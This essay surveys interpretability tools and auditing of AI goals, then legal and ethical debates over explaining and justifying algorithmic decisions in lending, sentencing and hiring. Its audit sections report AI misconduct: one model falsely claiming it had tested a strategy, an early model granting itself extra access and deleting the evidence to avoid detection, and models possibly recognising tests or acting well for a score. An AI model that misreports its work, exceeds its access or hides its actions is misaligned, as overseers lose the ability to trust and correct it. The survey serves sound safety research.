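Natural language autoencoders come closest to reading a model's aims directly. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the method in 2026. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few phrases of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those phrases alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

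Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that auditors now commonly use these tools before a company releases a model. They tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by asking it to guess a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. The model usually guessed better from English descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions can therefore reveal what a model has picked up about a person, including traits such as age that a lender or employer may not be allowed to use.

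Learning why a model did something is harder. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions with the right answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, and checked whether a reader of the English descriptions could have told that the mark caused the error. Scores on this task improved early in training and then levelled off, whatever refinements they tried. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

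Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found the same problem with behavior that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B explained a line of code that picks a random number. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts when the code named its two inputs "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. The agent did no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a third activation-reading tool than with the transcript alone. The English descriptions usually mentioned both the edited item and the behavior, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

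Questions about proxies have this form, since they ask whether the lender's decision would have been different if the applicant had lived in the south. But the agent in this test could only read. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, someone with full access can change the district and run the model again. Their result therefore shows a weakness in today's reading tools more than a limit on what anyone could find out.

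Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the deeper objection that training checks only whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A description could therefore pick out an activation while misdescribing what it does, just as "the third house on the left" helps a postman find a house without telling him who lives there. For example, researchers have found an internal state that tracks whether a model is in a test or in real use, and they can shift it in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might be a belief about being tested or might just register that a prompt looks artificial, and both would respond to the same interventions.

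### How well auditors can read the strongest models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an audit of this kind. An AI investigator used a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in English, to examine transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, most of them from an early version of the model. It looked for places where the activations seemed to differ from what the model wrote. In one transcript, the model reported that its new strategy for a browser game had won "in my runs", though it had no way to run anything. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

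An audit can confirm a specific suspicion more easily than it can rule out every hidden goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. It also lists reasons this might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed the report's case using only the company's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment. As of December 2026, then, auditors can find some goals in the strongest models but can't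 show that they have found all of them.

### One network, several explanations

Even complete access to a network may not produce a single account of what it is doing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. There are several ways to work this out, such as checking that at least one input is on but not both, or checking whether only the first is on or only the second is.

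The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possibility. They found 85 different parts that could each do the whole task perfectly on its own. They then tested the two methods by changing the network's internal values and checking whether its answers changed as each method predicted. Both passed perfectly, and the researchers could locate them in the network in 159 ways. Larger networks with harder tasks might leave less room for rival explanations, but we can't know that from this experiment.

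A goal is an explanation of this sort, so two goals might fit the same network. Complete knowledge of the weights would help if the goals imply different actions in some case, because researchers could calculate what the network does there. If they imply the same actions in every case, the choice between them may not matter, at least for predicting what the network will do. Méloux and colleagues mention this practical attitude as one option. Williams and colleagues go further, arguing that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts and that the best choice depends on what the researchers want to know.

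In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more concerned that researchers' claims go beyond their evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, in which each rung needs stronger evidence than the one below. The table applies the ladder to a network that refuses loans to many members of group A.

| Rung | What researchers learn | What they still can't conclude |
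|---|---|---|
| Association | A pattern is active in most refusals of A applicants | That the pattern has any effect on refusals |
| Intervention | Suppressing the pattern lowers refusals on the applications tested | That this is the network's only route to refusal, or that the effect extends to new kinds of application |
| Counterfactual | This applicant would have got the loan if the pattern had been suppressed | That the same is true of other applicants |

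None of these findings alone would show that the network has the goal of keeping group A out, because a goal should explain what the network does across many cases, including new ones. A pattern that stands for "fewer loans to group A" might also be active because the network is processing a complaint about discrimination. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction between believing that a house is on fire and intending to set it on fire. They say researchers have barely begun to investigate whether AI systems have anything like that distinction internally.

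These are all limits on what people know. Better tools, stronger auditors and more careful experiments may remove many of them, and assuming full transparency removes them all by definition.

### What auditors know before they start

The teams in the reward-hacking game had to find an objective that the people who planted it had already judged to be bad. That judgment was reasonable, since hardly anyone wants a model that games its training, but it meant the game didn't test whether the teams could tell a good objective from a bad one. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes alignment auditing as a search for "undesired or hidden objectives". Facts about the model can establish that an objective is hidden but not that it is undesired, which depends on what somebody wants.

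The 14 behaviors in AuditBench show how much this matters. Sheshadri and colleagues call all of them concerning, and most readers would agree about the model that invents citations. Other behaviors on the list are more debatable:

- One model cares strongly about animal welfare and withholds information when users might harm animals.
- One is skeptical of AI regulation when it discusses particular laws.
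- One always flatters the user, in a way that its own description calls "sensible and appropriate".

An animal charity might want the first of these behaviors, while a hunter would probably find it infuriating. An auditor that discovers any of the three gets a full score, because the scoring only compares its guesses with the planted behavior.

The researchers ran into the problem themselves. They hadn't removed Llama's existing odd habits, so an auditor might report something problematic that nobody had planted. They note that this makes it harder to say who has won. Someone would have to decide whether the habit was a problem before giving credit for finding it.

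Anthropic had to make decisions like this about its own model. Its audit found cases in which the model seemed to represent its own action as wrong or against the rules but described it as routine, sometimes while getting around a control. Anthropic concluded that none of the cases it found indicated significant misalignment concerns, and noted that earlier models had shown similar behavior. Someone less tolerant could accept all the same transcripts and descriptions as accurate and still think the company should have delayed the release.

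### A goal that everyone can see

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to talk to patients who are deciding whether to have an operation. Of every 100 patients who refuse the operation, 30 die within five years. Of every 100 who accept, 20 die, but another 20 have lasting nerve pain. Researchers have read the assistant completely and found that its goal is to get more patients to accept. The assistant says nothing false and gives every patient all the figures. But it starts with the death rates, mentions the nerve pain later, and ends with the true story of someone who recovered well.

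When patients get a neutral leaflet, 600 out of 1,000 accept the operation. After talking to the assistant, 750 do. If the extra 150 patients are like the others, the assistant prevents about 15 deaths and leaves about 30 more people with lasting pain.

Two doctors on the hospital's ethics committee have seen all of this. One wants to keep the assistant, because patients hear the truth and 15 more of them live. The other wants to switch it off, because it arranges the facts to produce a decision the hospital has already chosen. They agree about the assistant's features, goal and effects, but disagree about whether a hospital may steer a patient's choice for the patient's own good.

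More facts might bring them closer. If a survey found that 140 of the 150 extra patients were glad they had the operation, the second doctor might change her mind. But she might instead say that patients are entitled to decide for themselves after a balanced account, even if every one of them is grateful later. In that case, no discovery about the assistant or the patients would persuade her, though a good argument might.

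The hospital could tell patients at the start that the assistant will try to persuade them. This would satisfy some critics, and it might be the best compromise. But the doctors would still have to decide whether a warning is enough for someone who is frightened and has just had bad news. Williams and colleagues recommend philosophical work on manipulation and nudging for questions like this, which can help people decide which kinds of influence call for intervention.

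Keeping users engaged is another goal that people can know about and still disagree on. Few people mind if a language course tries to bring its students back every day, but many would object if a companion chatbot did the same to a lonely man who talks to it for three hours each evening, even if he says he is happier. Others would answer that he is an adult and can choose his own company.

Anthropic tested a related case, in which a simulated user had become heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model declined the user's requests to make major life decisions for them and kept suggesting friends, family and a therapist. Anthropic thought the model had handled this well. Someone who puts more weight on what adults ask for might find the same conduct paternalistic.

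The descriptions of the model's activations in that conversation included "scoring-maximizing model-written response to an emotional support prompt", although nobody had mentioned a score. A model that behaves well for a grade might behave worse when it expects no grade, and researchers can test that by comparing its conduct in the two situations. Someone might also object to kindness for the sake of a score even if it never varies. That objection is about motives, and no experiment on the model would show whether it is right.

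### When finding the goal is enough

Almost everyone would find some goals unacceptable without hearing any arguments. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that gave itself more access to a computer system than it should have had, then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations characterized the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. Once engineers were confident that this description was accurate, they would hardly need an ethical debate to recognize a problem. The same is true of a model that plans to sabotage its developer's work, or of a lender's network that searches for respectable excuses to refuse group A.

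The thesis has a limit. Where nearly everyone accepts the norm for judging a goal, finding the goal settles in practice whether it is acceptable. Many of the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers are like this. In these cases, the difficulty is almost entirely in finding out what a model is trying to do, so better interpretability is worth the effort.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for such work in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They argue that alignment concerns what a model optimizes for, and so "cannot be fully established without interpretability". For instance, they doubt that testing a model from the outside could rule out a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An auditor might try any number of prompts without thinking of the trigger.

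The best tools in AuditBench worked from outside the model, and the results show that prompting is often a better way to find a planted behavior. This doesn't refute Orgad and colleagues, because their question is how anyone could establish that there is nothing left to find. They also acknowledge that much interpretability research has had little practical effect, and that simpler methods such as prompting often control models better.

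Orgad and colleagues claim that interpretability is necessary for establishing alignment. It would be sufficient only if knowing a model's goal were enough to tell whether it was acceptable, and they don't argue for that. They define an interpretability finding as actionable when it guides people's decisions toward an objective outside interpretability, such as safety, so the objective has to come from somewhere else. The ethical frameworks that Williams and colleagues call for could supply it, so both papers can be right.

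Orgad and colleagues expect that verifying that a model's goals match human goals will become necessary as AI advances. The only difficulty is what this means when people's goals differ. Sabotage doesn't raise this problem, because practically all humans have the same goal. In the hospital, however, perfect interpretability could show that the assistant's goal matches the first doctor's, and the second doctor would still vote to switch it off.

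## What has to be added to an explanation to justify a decision

Two doctors on a hospital's ethics committee could both explain what an AI assistant does and still disagree about whether the hospital can justify using it. An explanation gives the causes of something, while a justification gives reasons to think it is right, or at least permissible. People often mistake an explanation for a justification, especially when the explanation makes sense to them.

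### How understanding turns into approval

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two problems. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for anyone to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but can't see why they would work. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the one that came with the computer. An employer could publish a simple hiring rule based on this finding, and applicants would still wonder what browsers have to do with how long someone stays in a job.

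Full transparency removes inscrutability by definition, but a fully transparent model can still be nonintuitive. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A description of a model's rules, however clear, does not show whether the rules are sound or fair.
2. People usually get from the description to a verdict by intuition. They think of a story that would account for a rule, and they accept or reject the rule because of the story.
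3. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would not have thought of, and many of these come with no story.
4. For such patterns, more detail about the model won't help. People have to ask why the model has these rules, which means asking how its developers built it and what they were trying to do.

Intuition can be very good at catching mistakes. Researchers once trained a model on hospital records to predict how pneumonia patients would fare, and it learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. Anyone who knows a little about asthma would find this suspicious. The asthma patients did better because they had been watching their breathing and came to the hospital earlier, and because doctors treated them more quickly, since they seemed to be at higher risk. But suppose the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk of death. Selbst and Barocas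 think it would be wrong to dismiss this as a quirk of the data, yet even a specialist might have no idea how to interpret it.

Intuition can also make a false story seem convincing. One image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the background. This is easy to explain, since wolves often live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow and had to look it up. They suspect that the opposite finding would have seemed just as natural.

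When intuition is not enough, they want developers to document their choices. For a credit model, the records would show whether the lender was trying to avoid defaults, maximize profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook. The records would also show which data the lender did without because of the cost, and how it uses the scores. One lender might automatically refuse everyone with more than a 50% chance of default, while a credit union might have an officer review everyone between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender might use the same predictions to find people in neglected neighborhoods who would accept an overpriced loan, a practice anyone can condemn without looking at the model.

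Records can also contain reasons that no study of the finished model would reveal. Suppose a lender's model uses social media data in ways nobody understands, and refuses Black applicants more often than others. If a lawyer asks the engineer in court why the data matters, the engineer can only answer that it predicts default. But her records might show that she also tested a version without the data, and that the racial gap was wider in that version. That is a reason to use the data, even if nobody knows why it works.

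Under this proposal, developers must give their reasons to the public if the law requires them to publish an impact statement. If the law only requires them to keep records, they must give their reasons to a court or regulator that asks. Selbst and Barocas admit that some models will remain strange and hard to judge even then. Accurate records can also mislead. For example, the exclusion lender could file an entirely true memo about how well district predicts default.

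### Would a causal story be enough?

Perhaps the browser rule lacks only a causal explanation. If researchers found out why people who install browsers stay in their jobs, the employer would know whether it was measuring something relevant. A causal explanation would also help with the district card, because it would show which of the two situations the lender is in.

Selbst and Barocas reply that causes can be as strange as correlations. What people do may depend on their mood, how they slept and what they ate, and a causal account that included all of this could be true without being any easier to assess. They think using causes would make predictions more reliable but not help people compare a model with their values.

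Even a simple causal explanation may support different conclusions for different uses. A hospital predicting how many patients with pneumonia will die next month should keep the asthma rule, because patients with asthma will still get prompt treatment. It must drop the rule when deciding whom to send home, because patients with asthma would then lose the treatment that kept them alive. The causal explanation settles both questions only because everyone agrees that the patients should live.

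The managers of the store whose shifts clash with school hours know exactly why women tend to leave sooner, but they may still disagree about what to aim for. One might conclude that the store should hire fewer women with children, and another that it should change the shifts. A causal story is probably the most useful thing to add to a description of a model, because it can expose false justifications, such as the claim in world 1 that living in the north makes people default. People still have to choose among the justifications it doesn't rule out.

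### One sentencing tool, several verdicts

That choice may depend on why they think discrimination is wrong. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, show this with tools that predict whether a convicted person will reoffend. Courts may give longer sentences to people these tools rate as high-risk. Traditional tools use a few variables that people have chosen. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for instance, uses 12, including age, marital status and history of alcohol abuse. These tools normally leave out race, but their variables may reveal something about it. A machine-learning tool with far more data might find a perfect proxy, a combination of permitted variables that captures the whole correlation between race and recorded reoffending. Adding race to the tool would then change nobody's rating.

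Davies and Douglas ask how wrong it would be to use a perfect proxy, setting aside whether doing so is literally direct discrimination. They compare it with using a traditional tool, which contains an imperfect proxy, and with using a machine-learning tool that takes race as an input. The table gives their answers under several accounts of what makes discrimination wrong.

| What makes discrimination wrong | Perfect proxy compared with a traditional tool | Perfect proxy compared with using race openly |
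|---|---|---|
| It penalizes people for things they can't control | No clear difference, since both use things like age | No clear difference |
| It fails to treat people as individuals | Probably less wrong, since the new tool draws finer distinctions | No clear difference |
| It has bad effects that don't depend on anyone's beliefs, such as a group's larger share of long sentences | Better or worse, depending on how the old tool represented the link with race | Equally wrong, since the ratings are the same |
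| It has bad effects that do depend on beliefs, such as humiliation | Depends on what people know | Depends on how people see the two practices |
| It comes from disrespectful attitudes | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| It expresses disrespect, whatever anyone intends | More wrong than at least some traditional tools | Possibly just as wrong |

Judged by its effects, a perfect proxy for race could be better than an imperfect one, which may exaggerate the link between race and reoffending. Suppose members of a group are poorer than average, which makes reoffending more likely, but have stronger family ties, which make it less likely. A traditional tool that records poverty and ignores family ties will overestimate the group's risk. A machine-learning tool that captures both would rate fewer of the group's members as high-risk.

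The argument about expressing disrespect relies on a story about two towns. Everyone in Springfield hates the people of Shelbyville, the only other town nearby. Nobody realizes that everyone in Springfield is white and everyone in Shelbyville is Black, or that Black families founded Shelbyville after racism and economic disadvantage drove them out of Springfield. The hatred continues after these facts become widely known. Davies and Douglas think that refusing to deal with people from Shelbyville now expresses racial disrespect, even when the person refusing hasn't learned the facts. This would be much less clear if Springfield were 55% white and Shelbyville 55% Black. Similarly, once people know that a sentencing tool contains a perfect proxy for an oppressed group, a court that keeps using it and does nothing to reduce the harm may show as much disrespect as one that uses race openly.

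Two people could agree on every prediction a new tool makes and still disagree about adopting it. Someone who objects mainly to crude generalizations might welcome it as an improvement on the old one, though an improved tool could still be wrong to use. Someone who objects to what sorting people by race expresses might see little difference between the new tool and a form that asks for each defendant's race. Further facts matter on most of these accounts, but the moral theory determines which facts to look for. A person who cares about effects has to find out who gets the long sentences, and a person who cares about humiliation has to find out what defendants believe.

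The definition of a perfect proxy covers more than the story about the two towns suggests. In world 2, where only district affects default, adding group to the lender's card would change no predictions, so district would be a perfect proxy for group even though a fifth of northerners belong to B. In world 1, where district is useful only because it reveals group, adding group would change every prediction, so district would not be a perfect proxy. The comparison of effects still holds, because a lender in world 2 would make the same decisions with or without group as an input. The argument about disrespect is weaker, because "northerner" doesn't pick out exactly the members of A, whereas "from Shelbyville" picks out exactly the region's Black residents.

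If Davies and Douglas are right, deleting race from a machine-learning tool may not make it any less wrong. Their argument also weakens one objection to correcting such a tool by race, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. Even if the correction is direct discrimination, the uncorrected tool may be about as bad.

### Reasons for the person affected

People who disagree about why discrimination is wrong may still agree that someone who is fired because of a model's score deserves an explanation. In Washington, D.C., the school system based firing decisions partly on a model's scores, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the scores. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation, which protects their ability to have a say in the rules, plan their lives around them, and challenge mistakes or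 unfairness. The duty to explain falls on decision-makers in hierarchical institutions, public or private, that people can't realistically avoid.

These decision-makers would owe each person two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation tells people what they generally have to do to get a better result. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it. Kyle Behm needed a normative one. He failed to get any of the low-skilled jobs he applied for in 2012 and 2013, and a friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's place would not have filed one. They wouldn't know how to interpret a red score unless someone told them what it was supposed to measure and why that mattered for the job.

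A general account of the rule can be enough to show that a decision is wrong. When an Australian government algorithm sent people false notices of welfare debt, campaigners publicized that it assumed everyone earned their income evenly over the year. People with seasonal work could then show that their notices were wrong without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own case. For more complicated systems, Vredenburgh wants people to have free access to experts, similar to welfare caseworkers, who could also notice patterns across many cases.

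A northern applicant would need such an expert. The repayment lender could tell her its rule and its reason, which is that northerners default more often. That would be true in both worlds, and she couldn't challenge it without data on defaults by group. Vredenburgh also accepts that an explanation is of little use without a way to appeal. She discusses the worry that a simplified account of a complex model could make people think they understand the model when they don't. If a system distributes serious harms and people can't find out how to avoid them, the right would forbid the system.

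Babic and Cohen argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (2023) that most explanation software gives people only an illusion of understanding. The software produces a simple account of a complicated model's decision after the fact. Several accounts may fit the same decision, and none has to be the actual reason for it. Babic and Cohen conclude that such accounts often can't support judgments such as blame, because blaming people usually requires knowing why they really acted as they did. Lawmakers who want real reasons could require models that are simple enough to read directly, such as short decision trees. In some cases, including some in medicine, that would mean using a less accurate model, and Babic and Cohen think it is better to acknowledge this loss of accuracy than to hide it.

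Their criticism affects the part of Vredenburgh's proposal that relies on simplified descriptions of complex models, but not the demand for the reasons behind a rule, which people have to supply. Full transparency would answer the criticism, because everyone would know how the model really worked. But the exclusion lender deserves more blame than the repayment lender for using the same card, so people could know how the model worked and still not know whom to blame.

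### Reasons for a court

Grimmelmann and Westreich, in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, would make employers explain themselves in court. They present their view as a ruling by the supreme court of Zootopia, a state populated by talking animals, whose police department uses a model to choose recruits. The model predicts job performance, but it selects almost only carnivores, and nobody knows why it does either. The court looks at four officers from the data:

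| Officer | Diet | Actual performance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

Officers with a score of 100 have an average performance of 100, and those with a score of 150 average 150, so the model predicts performance. But anyone who knew only what the officers ate could predict performance equally well. The department hires applicants who score at least 120, so it would hire Bert and reject Charles, who does the job better.

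In the fictional case, the lower courts accepted the correlation with performance as proof of business necessity. Grimmelmann and Westreich would also require the employer to explain why the model works once it has a disparate impact. A good explanation would trace a chain of causes from the model's inputs to job performance without going through the protected attribute. If liking a certain song predicts good police work, the department might show that fast music makes officers exercise more, and that fitter officers catch more criminals.

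Grimmelmann and Westreich put this burden on the employer because it controls the model and has the data. Under the Attorney General's memorandum, employers might gain by refusing to look into their models. They would gain nothing by refusing under Grimmelmann and Westreich's test, because it doesn't depend on what the employer knows.

For the district card, the lender could cite the failing employer in world 2 but would have no explanation in world 1. But the exclusion lender could give the same explanation in world 2 as its competitor, so a court would still need a separate test of intention. Selbst and Barocas object that an unexplained correlation may reflect some unknown but harmless trait. The lender with the social media data would lose if it had to explain the correlation, even though the data had narrowed the racial gap. An employer might also win with a plausible but false story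 about songs and exercise, so the outcome depends heavily on how much evidence the court demands.

If the employer's explanation succeeds, the plaintiff has to show that a less discriminatory model would work about as well. Plaintiffs usually have to do this without the employer's data, model or computing power. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose a method that requires fewer resources. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models, then uses a formula to estimate the best combinations of accuracy and equality that a model as large as the employer's could achieve. If the employer's model falls well short of them, a less discriminatory alternative should exist. The employer would have to hand over only a small sample of its training data and estimates of the size of its model and training set. So far, Cen and colleagues have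 tested the method on artificial data. Their formula covers one measure of accuracy and one of equality, which is whether groups receive favorable decisions at the same rate.

Even with a perfect estimate, the court would still have a choice to make. The district card avoids 90 defaults, with a gap of 60 percentage points between the two groups' refusal rates. If the lender instead refused 400 northerners and 100 southerners chosen by lot, it would avoid about 84 defaults, and the gap would fall to 36 points. Someone has to decide whether the smaller gap justifies about six more defaults, and whether it is fair to refuse anyone a loan by lottery.

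### Reasons for the public

Their answer may depend on why members of A live in the north. *Beyond Model Interpretability* calls this kind of account a socio-structural explanation, because it covers the institutions, customs and resources that shape a model's output from the outside. It gives the example of a teacher who decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A, but her thoughtful paper doesn't fully explain the grade, because if other students had also written thoughtful papers, only the best one could have got the A. Similarly, if landlords in the south turned an applicant's family away, the fact that she lives in the north is only part of the reason she was refused.

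Whoever uses the model would presumably have to give this explanation to the people who judge its effects, with help from those who have studied the town. They may not agree on an explanation. *Beyond Model Interpretability* lists three rival explanations of why women earn less than men: biology, women's own choices, and an economic structure that works against them. Even if everyone agreed on the history, that would not settle what a lender that had no part in it ought to do.

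In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system to the public when a government uses a model. They would have to explain why they chose its target, how well its developers trained it to meet that target, and who gains and loses. The United Kingdom had a debate of this kind after the pandemic led it to cancel A-level exams, which students take at the end of school. The government instead used an algorithm that based grades partly on each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

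A true explanation of one student's grade might have been that she needed a higher rank, but it would have hidden the larger problem. Officials also explained that they had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep grades in line with previous years, and the public could see which schools had lost out as a result. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their jobs. Pamuk notes that the algorithm had broken no law. People condemned it because it gave private schools yet another advantage over state schools.

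Openness alone may not start a public debate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania published a lot about the model that helps its staff decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether the model is biased, but in Pamuk's view, county officials have not justified their choices in a forum that the most affected families could reach. Public justification also requires people who pay attention and can punish officials.

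### Contested politics and fixed rules

Foreign students in the United States have far fewer sympathizers than state-school students, who have millions. In 2025, the State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, so that it could revoke their visas. Pamuk wants officials to explain how they defined terrorism and antisemitism, and how they weighed the risk of punishing an innocent student. Even if they explained all of this and most voters approved, a critic of Pamuk's proposal could say that it leaves too much to politics, and that a government should have to give reasons that nobody could reasonably reject, whatever the majority thinks.

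Pamuk rejects that standard because it leaves citizens with little to do except receive justifications. The critic can answer that rights are supposed to work this way, since an unpopular minority shouldn't have to win an argument with everyone else. That seems correct for rights, and Pamuk treats political accountability as an addition to the courts. But politics also shapes what the courts enforce. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and the CFPB removed it from the lending rules. British officials made a political choice when they decided that grades should match those of previous years. Making them give reasons in public let other people contest it.

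Another way to limit politics is to fix the rules in advance and have courts apply them. Lenders could then plan, applicants would know what to expect, and officials would have fewer chances to play favorites. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) responds to calls for new regulation by arguing that current discrimination law already does most of what new rules would do. One such fixed rule, which Grimmelmann and Westreich quote with approval, comes from a banking regulator's 1997 guidance. It accepts a variable in a credit model if the variable is statistically related to repayment and has an "understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness.

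Someone still has to decide what is understandable. District might pass in world 1 because people find it natural that some neighborhoods have more defaults, even though it is only a proxy there. The social media data would fail, even though it narrowed the racial gap. Selbst and Barocas point out that a rule for unexplained correlations must either allow or forbid them by default. Allowing them unless they are obviously wrong will let some proxies through, and forbidding them unless someone can explain them will exclude some useful and harmless variables. A numerical limit such as Swisher's avoids arguments about what is understandable, but it would let a lender refuse ten people because of their group, and the exam algorithm broke no fixed rule.

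Fixed rules work best for problems that people have seen many times. Hardly anyone needs a long inquiry to decide whether a lender may use race as an input. Selbst and Barocas expect more of these rules to emerge as developers document their choices. Once a flaw is well known, checking for it becomes part of ordinary care, and lawmakers could protect firms that check. Most lenders could then follow a checklist, which someone would have to revise whenever a model caused a harm it didn't cover.
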